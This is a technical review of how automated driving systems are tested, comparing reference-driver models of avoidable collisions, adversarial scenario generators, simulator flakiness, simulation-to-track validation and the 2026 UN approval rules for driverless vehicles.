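The rear car travels at *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b_min* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b_max*. The formula gives the gap the rear car needs to stop safely if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. When the gap is shorter, the rear car has to brake until the gap is safe again.

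For the same two cars, with ρ at 0.75 seconds, no acceleration, and braking limits of 6 and 7 m/s², the safe distance is 18.8 + 52.1 − 16.1 = 54.8 metres. The fuzzy model's proactive score uses the same calculation, plus a 2-metre margin, to determine when gentle braking should reach its maximum.

*Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes Waymo's tests of conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is never drunk, tired or distracted, and its reaction time depends on how the conflict develops. Real drivers are not always attentive, so NIEON sets a higher standard than the average driver.

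Real drivers' reaction times vary, so using a single value makes the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions too sharp. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) draws reaction times from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds, and limits braking to 6 m/s². The table below shows what would happen in the cut-in if all these drivers braked at that limit immediately after reacting. The last column shows the planner from the parameter search, which responds in one second and brakes at 8 m/s².

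| Gap | Careful and competent driver | Drivers with varied reaction times | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Avoids the collision | 98% avoid it | Avoids it |
| 18 m | Collides at 6.7 m/s | 62% avoid it | Avoids it |
| 12 m | Collides at 10 m/s | 0.2% avoid it | Collides at 8.2 m/s |

The classification of clear cases does not change, but at 18 metres most of these drivers would prevent a collision that the regulation's first driver could not.

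Some generators use a quicker rule instead of a second simulation. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare. The paper treats the result as weak evidence.

On the motorway, this rule can misclassify both cut-ins. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 49.6 metres of clear road to stop. Suppose it doesn't brake, has no room to steer and had an empty lane ahead before the cut-in. In the 12-metre case, the crash happens 1.2 seconds after the cut-in, so the two-second window includes a moment when the road was clear, and the rule classifies the collision as avoidable. In the 25-metre case, the other car is in the lane for the whole window, so the rule classifies the collision as unavoidable.

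### Searching for avoidable collisions

A tester can sort collisions after a search, but a search that rewards danger alone may return mostly unavoidable ones. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, were early to build avoidability into the search. They defined a collision as avoidable if the same ADS, rather than a reference driver, could have prevented it with different path planner weights for considerations such as harsh acceleration and danger.

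A sequential search first finds a collision and then looks for settings that prevent it, while a combined search looks for both at once. In a comparison of the two, the combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the sequential search found none, because the sequential search can settle on collisions so severe that no settings would prevent them.

The National Institute of Informatics (2020) points out in a summary of this work that settings that prevent one collision may not prevent others. In its next method, the team therefore looked for settings that prevent several collisions at once and stay close to the original settings. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, raise the more basic objection that a crash may come from faulty perception or planning logic, which no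 choice of weights can repair. The crash would then count as unavoidable under the definition, which would hide the fault.

Tran and colleagues map the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable encounters before testing any automated driving system. They count an encounter as avoidable if a reference model, the careful and competent driver, would not crash. They map this boundary for two manoeuvres by an oncoming car, a U-turn and a swerve around an obstacle. For example, when the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h in the second lane and the oncoming car starts a U-turn at 10 km/h, the reference driver crashes if the turn begins 15 metres away but not if it begins 16 metres away. They then test automated driving systems on encounters just on the avoidable side of the boundary.

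Autoware, a version of Autoware with automatic emergency braking, and six end-to-end driving systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs. At least one system got through each encounter without crashing, which supports classifying the encounters as avoidable. The emergency braking, which took over when time to collision fell below 2 seconds, prevented all of Autoware's U-turn collisions and left only three swerve collisions. This suggests that Autoware often crashed because it responded too late, not because it lacked braking power. The method needs no search, but someone has to define each type of manoeuvre by hand.

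### Keeping an escape open

FREA (2024) and *SaFeR*, from March 2026, check for an escape while the adversary is still moving. They ask whether any way of driving could still prevent a collision, not whether a particular driver would. *SaFeR* gives each moment a value h of −1 if the two vehicles are more than a threshold distance of 0.3 apart and 16 if they are closer. The value of a traffic state s is:

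V(s) = min over driving policies of the largest h from now on

If V is zero or less, at least one policy keeps the vehicles apart. The states where this is true make up the largest feasible region. Running the ADS repeatedly can't reveal the whole region, because it shows only what that ADS can do. FREA's method trains a neural network to estimate V from stored interactions, giving more weight to the better outcomes. *SaFeR* adopts this method, using 300,000 interactions.

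Twice a second, *SaFeR* takes the adversary's 20 most likely actions according to its traffic prior. Among the actions that leave the ego vehicle an escape, it chooses the one that brings the adversary closest. If none leaves an escape, it chooses the one with the lowest V.

The evaluation has two stages. In the first, the ego vehicle replays its recorded path, and the share of runs that end in a collision shows how threatening the adversary is. In the second, a planner called Diffusion Planner drives the ego vehicle, and the share of runs that it gets through is the solution rate. The results for 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset were:

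| Generator | Collisions with a replayed ego vehicle | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| *SaFeR* without the feasibility constraint | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| *SaFeR* | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

The constraint lowered *SaFeR*'s collision rate by about seven percentage points and raised its solution rate by 34, which is good evidence that the constraint removes many encounters in which a collision was unavoidable.

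The solution rate is a less reliable measure of avoidability. The paper concludes that most of ADV-BMT's collisions were theoretically unavoidable, but another planner might have avoided some that Diffusion Planner did not. Harmless scenarios also count as solved. For example, when *SaFeR* could choose from only 10 actions, collisions with the replayed vehicle fell to 20.3% and the solution rate rose to 90.1%. Diffusion Planner also drove the ego vehicle in some of the interactions used to train the feasibility network, which may give *SaFeR* an advantage.

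### CARS and its comparison

Xiao and colleagues introduced their generator, CARS, in May 2026. At every step, it scores the surrounding vehicles on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed, to choose the adversary. A new vehicle takes over only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, and such a switch happens in 12% to 16% of runs. The adversary is driven by a diffusion model that was first trained on recorded traffic, then trained with reinforcement learning to approach the ego vehicle and collide with it.

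On urban scenes from nuScenes, CARS produced 408 collisions, of which the fuzzy safety model would have avoided 362. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with RSS and with the Japanese driver model behind the regulation's careful and competent driver. They also ran three other generators through the same tests. The numbers of collisions marked "about" follow from the published percentages:

| Generator and setting | Collisions | Avoidable: fuzzy model | Avoidable: Japanese model | Avoidable: RSS | Time steps with implausible motion |
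|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | About 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Safe-Sim | About 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | About 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | About 470 | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0% |
| CARS, German roundabout | About 930 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 2.3% |

CARS has a large lead, but its exact size is uncertain. The designers of CARS ran all the other generators themselves. Safe-Sim's figure comes from 13 avoidable collisions out of about 29, so its true share could plausibly be from 28% to 62%. Bezier-CAT is a simple rule-based method inspired by CAT, not CAT itself. Its adversary's peak acceleration averaged 29 m/s², several times what a car can achieve.

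It is also unclear how much the reference driver contributed to the result. Xiao and colleagues say their generator targets avoidable collisions, but their reward formula covers only approaching the ego vehicle, hitting it and doing so quickly. They use the reference driver afterwards, to classify the collisions. CARS probably does well mainly because its adversary moves gently, with an average peak acceleration of 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.1 for STRIVE and 6.6 for Safe-Sim.

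The avoidable share also depends on the planner under test. Over a third of the avoidable collisions fell into the easiest class, in which the fuzzy model needs only comfortable braking. A good planner would avoid most of these, so a larger share of its remaining crashes would be unavoidable. A high avoidable share can therefore reflect a weak planner as well as a fair generator. The share for CARS stayed at 86% to 88% with two other planners, but all three planners were research models.

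The counterfactual calculation is also flawed, because it subtracts the reference driver's braking from the ADS's actual speed, which already reflects any braking by the ADS. If the ADS was slowing at 3 m/s² and the fuzzy model adds 6, the simulated car slows at 9, well above the model's own limit. If the ADS was accelerating, the simulated car brakes less than the model specifies. Olleja and colleagues avoided this by removing the original driver's braking before adding the reference driver's. Xiao and colleagues call 88.7% a lower bound on the avoidable share, but that is true only if the combined braking stays within what a car can do.

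### Drivers that only brake

The fuzzy model and the careful and competent driver never steer. A driver who can also steer could avoid any collision that these models avoid by braking, and might avoid some that they don't, so a crash by either model doesn't show that the collision was unavoidable. This is probably one reason for the low share at the roundabout, where cars approach from the side and slowing down may not take the ego vehicle out of the way.

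The choice of test can greatly change how many of STRIVE's collisions count as avoidable. Rempe and colleagues' solution search found a way to avoid 87% of them, but the fuzzy model would have avoided only 7.3% of those in the CARS comparison. Part of the gap comes from differences in planners and settings. But the solution search could also steer and knew in advance what the other cars would do, while the fuzzy model could only brake and had to react. The solution search therefore tests whether any escape existed. A driver can fairly be expected to avoid only the collisions that an ordinary response would have prevented, and the fuzzy model tests for those.

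### When the reference drivers disagree

On nuScenes, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on which driver the tester chose. Some of these differences come directly from the drivers' parameters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) includes a driver based on another paragraph of Regulation 157, which responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs 11.8 metres in the cut-in example, so it would just avoid the collision in the 12-metre case if it began responding at the same moment.

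A better way to choose is to compare the models with real drivers. Olleja and colleagues used 38 near-crashes in which a car cut in and an attentive driver braked in time, all taken from SHRP-2, a large American driving study. They replaced the driver's braking with the response of each of the regulation's two models. With no response at all, 24 of the 38 encounters would have ended in a crash.

The careful and competent driver model crashed in three encounters that the real drivers had survived. When it braked, it usually did so later than they did, by a median of half a second. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time is fixed regardless of urgency. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five cases. It once braked for a car two lanes away. An earlier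 study, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, found the same tendency in ordinary motorway traffic, where the model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

The first model can lead evaluators to excuse an ADS for a crash that ordinary drivers would have prevented, while the second can lead them to blame an ADS for a crash that a competent driver could not have prevented, because the model starts slowing down before there is any clear reason to. The sample is small and leaves out drivers who swerved instead of braking, but three crashes are still enough to cast doubt on the first model, because a model of a careful and competent driver should not crash where ordinary drivers didn't.

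Testers can partly address this by reporting results for several reference drivers, as Xiao and colleagues do. An ADS that crashes where all the reference drivers would have braked in time has a fault worth investigating first.

### Is a human standard enough?

Under Regulation 157, an ADS should prevent some collisions that a human could not. In the cut-in at 18 metres, the careful and competent driver crashes, but the planner from the parameter search doesn't. If testers count only avoidable collisions, a slower planner that crashes there gets the same score as the one that stops in time.

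The human standard is a reasonable minimum because it gives a definite answer and doesn't penalize an ADS for failing to foresee what it couldn't have foreseen. A standard based only on physics would be far stricter. In the cut-in example, a car braking at 8 m/s² with no reaction time would need a gap of only 6.25 metres to avoid a collision. To meet that standard, an ADS would have to brake before it could know that the other car was changing lanes, so it would often brake unnecessarily.

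But human reaction time is a poor reason to ignore every cut-in between 6 and 21 metres. Testers could report collisions in this range separately and use them to compare one ADS with another, or a new release with the old one. Impact speed is worth reporting too, even for collisions that no system avoids. In the 12-metre case, the planner reduces the impact speed from 10 m/s to 8.2 m/s, which cuts the energy of the impact by about a third.

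Regulators have not settled on one model of the competent driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal, for the newer UN rules on ADSs, to treat that driver as a general standard of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, and no single approach would be preferred. This would allow better models than the two in Regulation 157, but it would also let a manufacturer choose a reference driver that crashes in the same situations as its own system.

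## What a simulated failure is worth as evidence

If a competent driver would have avoided a simulated collision, the automated driving system probably has a fault, provided the simulation was accurate. An engineer can check the result by running the test again, trying it in another simulator or staging it with a real car on a test track. Many failures don't recur in these checks, and the system fails some tests it had previously passed.

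### Running the same test twice

A simulator ought to give the same result every time, because each run starts from the same state and uses the same equations and random numbers. In practice, many tests are flaky, which means that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nobody has changed anything. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five setups. Most setups had four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. The last column gives the share of tests with mixed verdicts on whichever requirement was least consistent:

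| Simulator | Driving system | Tests | Mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | CARLA's built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, with separate perception and planning | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, an end-to-end system | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG | BeamNG's built-in driver, in traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG | BeamNG's built-in driver, on an empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

The same simulator and driver produced both the highest and the lowest flakiness figures, so flakiness depends heavily on the test. On an empty road, a small difference between two runs is unlikely to grow.

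Flakiness also depends on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time among the possible causes of flakiness.

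Tiny timing differences can change a test's verdict. In near miss E from the parameter search, the cars came within 0.7 metres and would have collided if the planner had received its data 0.05 seconds later. This probably makes generated failures flakier than ordinary tests, because a search moves towards the boundary between near misses and crashes.

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see what differed between runs. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one, when the street disappeared from under the car. The rest involved unstable control or ordinary variation, such as a traffic light changing slightly earlier. They advise testers to investigate such failures instead of discarding them, which is sensible because real cars don't behave identically every time either. But a failure in three runs out of ten means a 30% risk on the road only if the simulator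 varies as reality does, which the study did not test.

Running each test once can miss most failures. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests when each was run once, and in 66 when each was run ten times. A test that could fail therefore did so in roughly 30% of runs. If an engineer changes the planner and reruns one of these tests, it will pass about 70% of the time even if the change did nothing. The engineer would need nine passes in a row to bring the chance of such a false success below 5%.

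Repeating every test ten times takes a lot of computation, so Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores were between 82% and 96% in the three setups they tried, high enough to reserve most repeats for the tests that need them.

### Trying another simulator

Repeating a test in the same simulator doesn't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time, such as giving tyres too much grip, but running the test in a second simulator might. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one to train SimFusion, their method for choosing between the two. The fast simulator for Autoware Mini gave the ADS the true positions of all obstacles and moved the car with a bicycle model. The detailed one simulated the lidar and the physics of the car's body.

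The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these matches were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about 4% to 7% of those where at least one did. The sample included scenarios from a search for failures, so the verdicts might match more often in ordinary driving, where both would usually be passes.

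For the cut-in, a search in the fast simulator alone covered about 610 scenarios per run, but none of the failures it reported also occurred in the detailed simulator. A search in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in half as many tests. The fast simulator's passes were also unreliable. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of them in the detailed simulator, 20% became failures in a test of emergency braking for a pedestrian, and 16% did for FrenetiX. They assumed throughout that the detailed simulator was correct, although they did not compare it with a real car.

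Another approach is to use several simulators during the search. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looked for winding roads on which lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. They had three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all five runs in every simulator that the search had not used. Only 47% of the failures from searches in one simulator were valid. An ensemble search, which ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads where their results were similar, raised the share to 70%. An earlier method, which searched in two simulators separately and compared the results afterwards, reached 65%.

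The ensemble did better partly because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed confirmation in only one more, whereas a failure from a single simulator needed confirmation in two. The best pair of simulators depended on the system under test. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one neural network but only 25% for another.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence when they have similar flaws. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies, so a failure in both could come from a shared assumption. When simulators disagree, the one that differs from the rest may be right. For example, a tester who discards every failure that only one simulator produces will miss a real fault that appears only in the simulator that models wet tyres properly. It is better to use agreement to decide which failures to investigate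 first.

### From the simulator to the track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes the most direct comparison with a real car, though Baidu has long since replaced the software it tested. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California. In the simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pause lasted. They classed a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which is only 0.4 metres more than the distance from the car's centre to its front bumper. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

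They then staged seven of these tests with a real Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

| Verdict in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.2 m | 2.1, 2.2, 4.0, 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.9 m | 1.6, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginally safe | 4.1 m | 7.2, 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginally safe | 4.8 m | 3.4, 8.0, 8.1, 8.5, 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
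| Marginally safe | 5.9 m | 1.9, 5.7, 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.5 m | 2.8, 7.9, 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 6.0 m | 6.4, 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Only one of the other 15 runs was unsafe. If the simulated and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests, which are expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs.

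The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one test, the smallest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. In another, also marginally safe, it was 5.9 metres in simulation, but there was a near miss at 1.9 metres on the track. Some of this variation came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

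To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest difference between two paths in position (in metres) or timing (in seconds). The simulated paths differed from one another by 1 to 4 on average, and from the real ones by 5 to 11. With a reliable limit on this difference, engineers could carry safety margins over from simulation to the track. For example, if real and simulated distances never differed by more than half a metre, a simulated distance of 5 metres would guarantee at least 4.5 metres on the track. With differences of 5 or more, the same simulated distance doesn't guarantee any distance on the track.

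The same test can fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues examined Apollo's data from the six unsafe track runs. In four of them, the planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They report no such analysis of the simulated failures, which may have had different causes. If so, an engineer who fixed only the fault found in simulation could leave the real one in place.

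Testers also need to repeat some of the simulated passes on the track. Passes outnumbered failures by about 50 to 1 in this study. Out of 1,000 simulated tests, about 20 would fail, and 12 or 13 of those would be unsafe on the track at the observed rate. If 2% of the 980 passes were also unsafe there, they would add nearly 20 unsafe tests, and a tester who staged only the failures would miss most of the unsafe tests.

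Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, made a larger comparison with a much smaller car. Three neural networks drove a 1:16-scale vehicle around a track without traffic, and then a simulated copy of the vehicle around a copy of the track. The researchers corrupted the camera images with blur, noise or artificial weather, or added patterns designed to mislead the network:

| Change to the images | Configurations | Same severity | Worse in reality | Worse in simulation |
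|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 285 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Misleading patterns | 36 | 56% | 0% | 44% |

The simulator underestimated the effect of poor images and overestimated the effect of deliberate attacks on them. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes the attacks less effective. Generators that add calculated pixel patterns may therefore find many failures that would never occur on the road.

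Their study also offers a way to decide which simulated passes to recheck. The simulated car completed the track without a failure in 86 configurations, but the real car failed in 25 of them. The researchers estimated each network's uncertainty in simulation by randomly switching off parts of it and measuring how much its steering predictions varied. Testing only the more uncertain half of the passes on the real track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. The method would need testing on a full-size car in traffic, where a network can be confident and wrong about what another driver will do.

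In a more recent closed-road test, a real vehicle handled two ScenGE scenarios badly in 20 of 30 runs. ScenGE's simulated failures came from other driving systems, so the test shows that the scenarios were hard for a real vehicle, but not that the simulator had predicted how that vehicle would fail.

### Failures without an adversary

Waymo recalled its robotaxis in May 2026 because they could drive onto flooded roads, and again in June because they could enter closed construction zones. In both cases, the ADS could fail without any other driver doing anything dangerous.

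Generators built around an adversarial vehicle would have been unlikely to find these failures. CAT, SEAL and CARS change how another vehicle moves, which cannot flood a road or close a lane. Their measures of danger are also unsuitable. Suppose the ego vehicle drives past a row of cones into a closed lane at 25 m/s, and the lane happens to be empty. Time-to-collision is infinite, nothing is nearby and no collision occurs, so the run scores the same as a drive along an open road, and a search that maximises danger would discard it.

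Other kinds of search could find such failures if an engineer set them up for it. DriveFuzz already varies puddles, and most of the failures that SafePlanner found in Apollo were not collisions. For construction zones, a search could vary the positions of cones, signs and barriers and count any entry into the closed area as a failure. The fitness function could be the distance the ego vehicle travels past the first cone. But someone has to think of construction zones first. None of the DeepScenario collisions, for example, involved roadworks.

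Flooding is harder to simulate because the automated driving system has to determine from its sensor data whether the water is too deep. The simulator therefore has to reproduce how standing water appears in camera images and how it reflects laser pulses. The Waymo World Model can generate a flooded street, but realistic images aren't enough if the simulated lidar returns are wrong.

Simulation is more useful once a failure is known, because engineers can test a correction on many variations of that failure. But the correction may still not be enough. Sataua reported that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company's corrections in May. The tests may not have included closures like the later ones, or real closures may have been harder to recognise than simulated ones. Engineers would need to find out which, because the first problem requires more varied scenarios and the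 second requires a better simulator.

### What approval rules require

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules were adopted both as UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and as a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries with different regulatory systems, such as the United States.

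The rules require a safety case like the one Waymo uses for its releases. It must show that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers also need an auditable safety management system and must report serious events once the vehicles are in service. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real-road driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

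Manufacturers have to show that each of these test methods is credible. A late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. Under the same amendment, the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when such tests are "conducted or required", which suggests that the regulation does not demand a track test for every simulated result. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers how an automated driving system (ADS) behaves in ordinary traffic, in critical situations and after a technical failure.

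Suppose a manufacturer claims that its ADS avoids every cut-in collision that a competent driver would avoid, and supports the claim with 10,000 simulated cut-ins. The manufacturer has to explain why those cut-ins are representative and why the simulator is accurate for hard braking at motorway speed. If five of the runs end in avoidable collisions, it has to repair the ADS, narrow the claim or show that the simulator was wrong. The last option is the cheapest, so the manufacturer may be tempted to question the simulator only when the ADS fails a test. Requiring manufacturers to state the simulator's limits should help, especially if they do so before they see the results.

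The UN rules do not appear to set a minimum level of scenario coverage or realism. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley similarly notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the January draft did not prescribe a single performance threshold.

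Two international standards help manufacturers organise this evidence. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers following it reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate an ADS using scenarios, based on which dangers are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Neither standard sets a percentage of scenarios that every developer must cover.

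The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closer to a numerical target. Its original text gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This limit measures risk, not coverage or realism, and road driving alone can't confirm before approval that a vehicle meets it. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, according to the formula for crash-free miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A manufacturer therefore has to rely partly on simulation, and the reliability of its estimated death rate depends on how accurate the simulated crash rate is.

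Regulators have good reasons not to set a standard coverage or realism score yet. Existing realism scores can penalise the hard braking that precedes real crashes, and manufacturers could tune their systems to any fixed list of scenarios. But without a common measure, two approval authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Regulators could reduce this problem without agreeing on a single score by requiring manufacturers to report how many simulated failures they found, how many they reproduced on a track and why they dismissed the rest.

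### What engineers at one carmaker use

The rules leave so much to manufacturers that their own testing practices matter a great deal. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one unnamed carmaker. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners first listed 12 open problems in testing, which five people then rated from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated problems, both at 4.4, were how a system's architecture should affect testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end ADS is complete. The credibility of simulation was rated 4.2.

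Song and colleagues then searched for research on the two top-rated problems, chose 17 papers from nearly 1,400 and presented them to the practitioners. All but one of the papers were about generating critical scenarios. The practitioners judged the methods from these presentations without trying them, so their comments show which methods looked useful to them but not whether those methods work.

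They already use one family of methods for estimating rare failures. Subset simulation breaks a very small probability into a series of larger ones:

P(crash) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(crash | F_k)

Each F is a more dangerous condition than the one before. For example, F₁ might mean that two cars come within 10 metres of each other, and F₂ that they come within 5. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the crash probability is one in a million. The tester can estimate each step's probability from a moderate number of runs by randomly changing the most dangerous runs so far. The practitioners warned that this becomes difficult when a scenario has many parameters.

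They also liked a method that uses braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest encounters an ADS should still be able to handle. Differences between two software versions are easiest to see near that limit. The method resembles the benchmark that Tran and colleagues built around the careful and competent driver, and it excludes unavoidable collisions from the start.

Their doubts were mostly about realism and complexity. They found the scenarios from one reinforcement-learning method hard to interpret and thought rewarding any broken rule could lead to implausible traffic. They also questioned whether a real camera would record anything like the calculated pixel changes, and the results from the small-scale car support that doubt. But they considered an adversarial pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss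 all or part of a pedestrian.

Some promising methods didn't fit the company's tools. Many of its scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely search or change, so they are of little use to a fuzzer that needs to move every car. Methods that combine several large models would also take a lot of engineering to install. The practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods before they invested in any.

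Only one of the 17 papers dealt with completeness. It proposed selecting recorded examples of each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and generating plausible variations by learning how the examples' parameters vary together. The practitioners found this highly relevant, but they still didn't know how much coverage to aim for, how much they could achieve, how to measure it or how it relates to safety.

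The cut-in shows why measuring coverage is difficult. If a tester divides each of the cut-in's three parameters into ten ranges, there are 1,000 combinations, and 1,000 well-chosen tests cover all of them. Adding rain, light and the curve of the road, with ten ranges each, makes a million combinations, and the same tests cover 0.1% of them.
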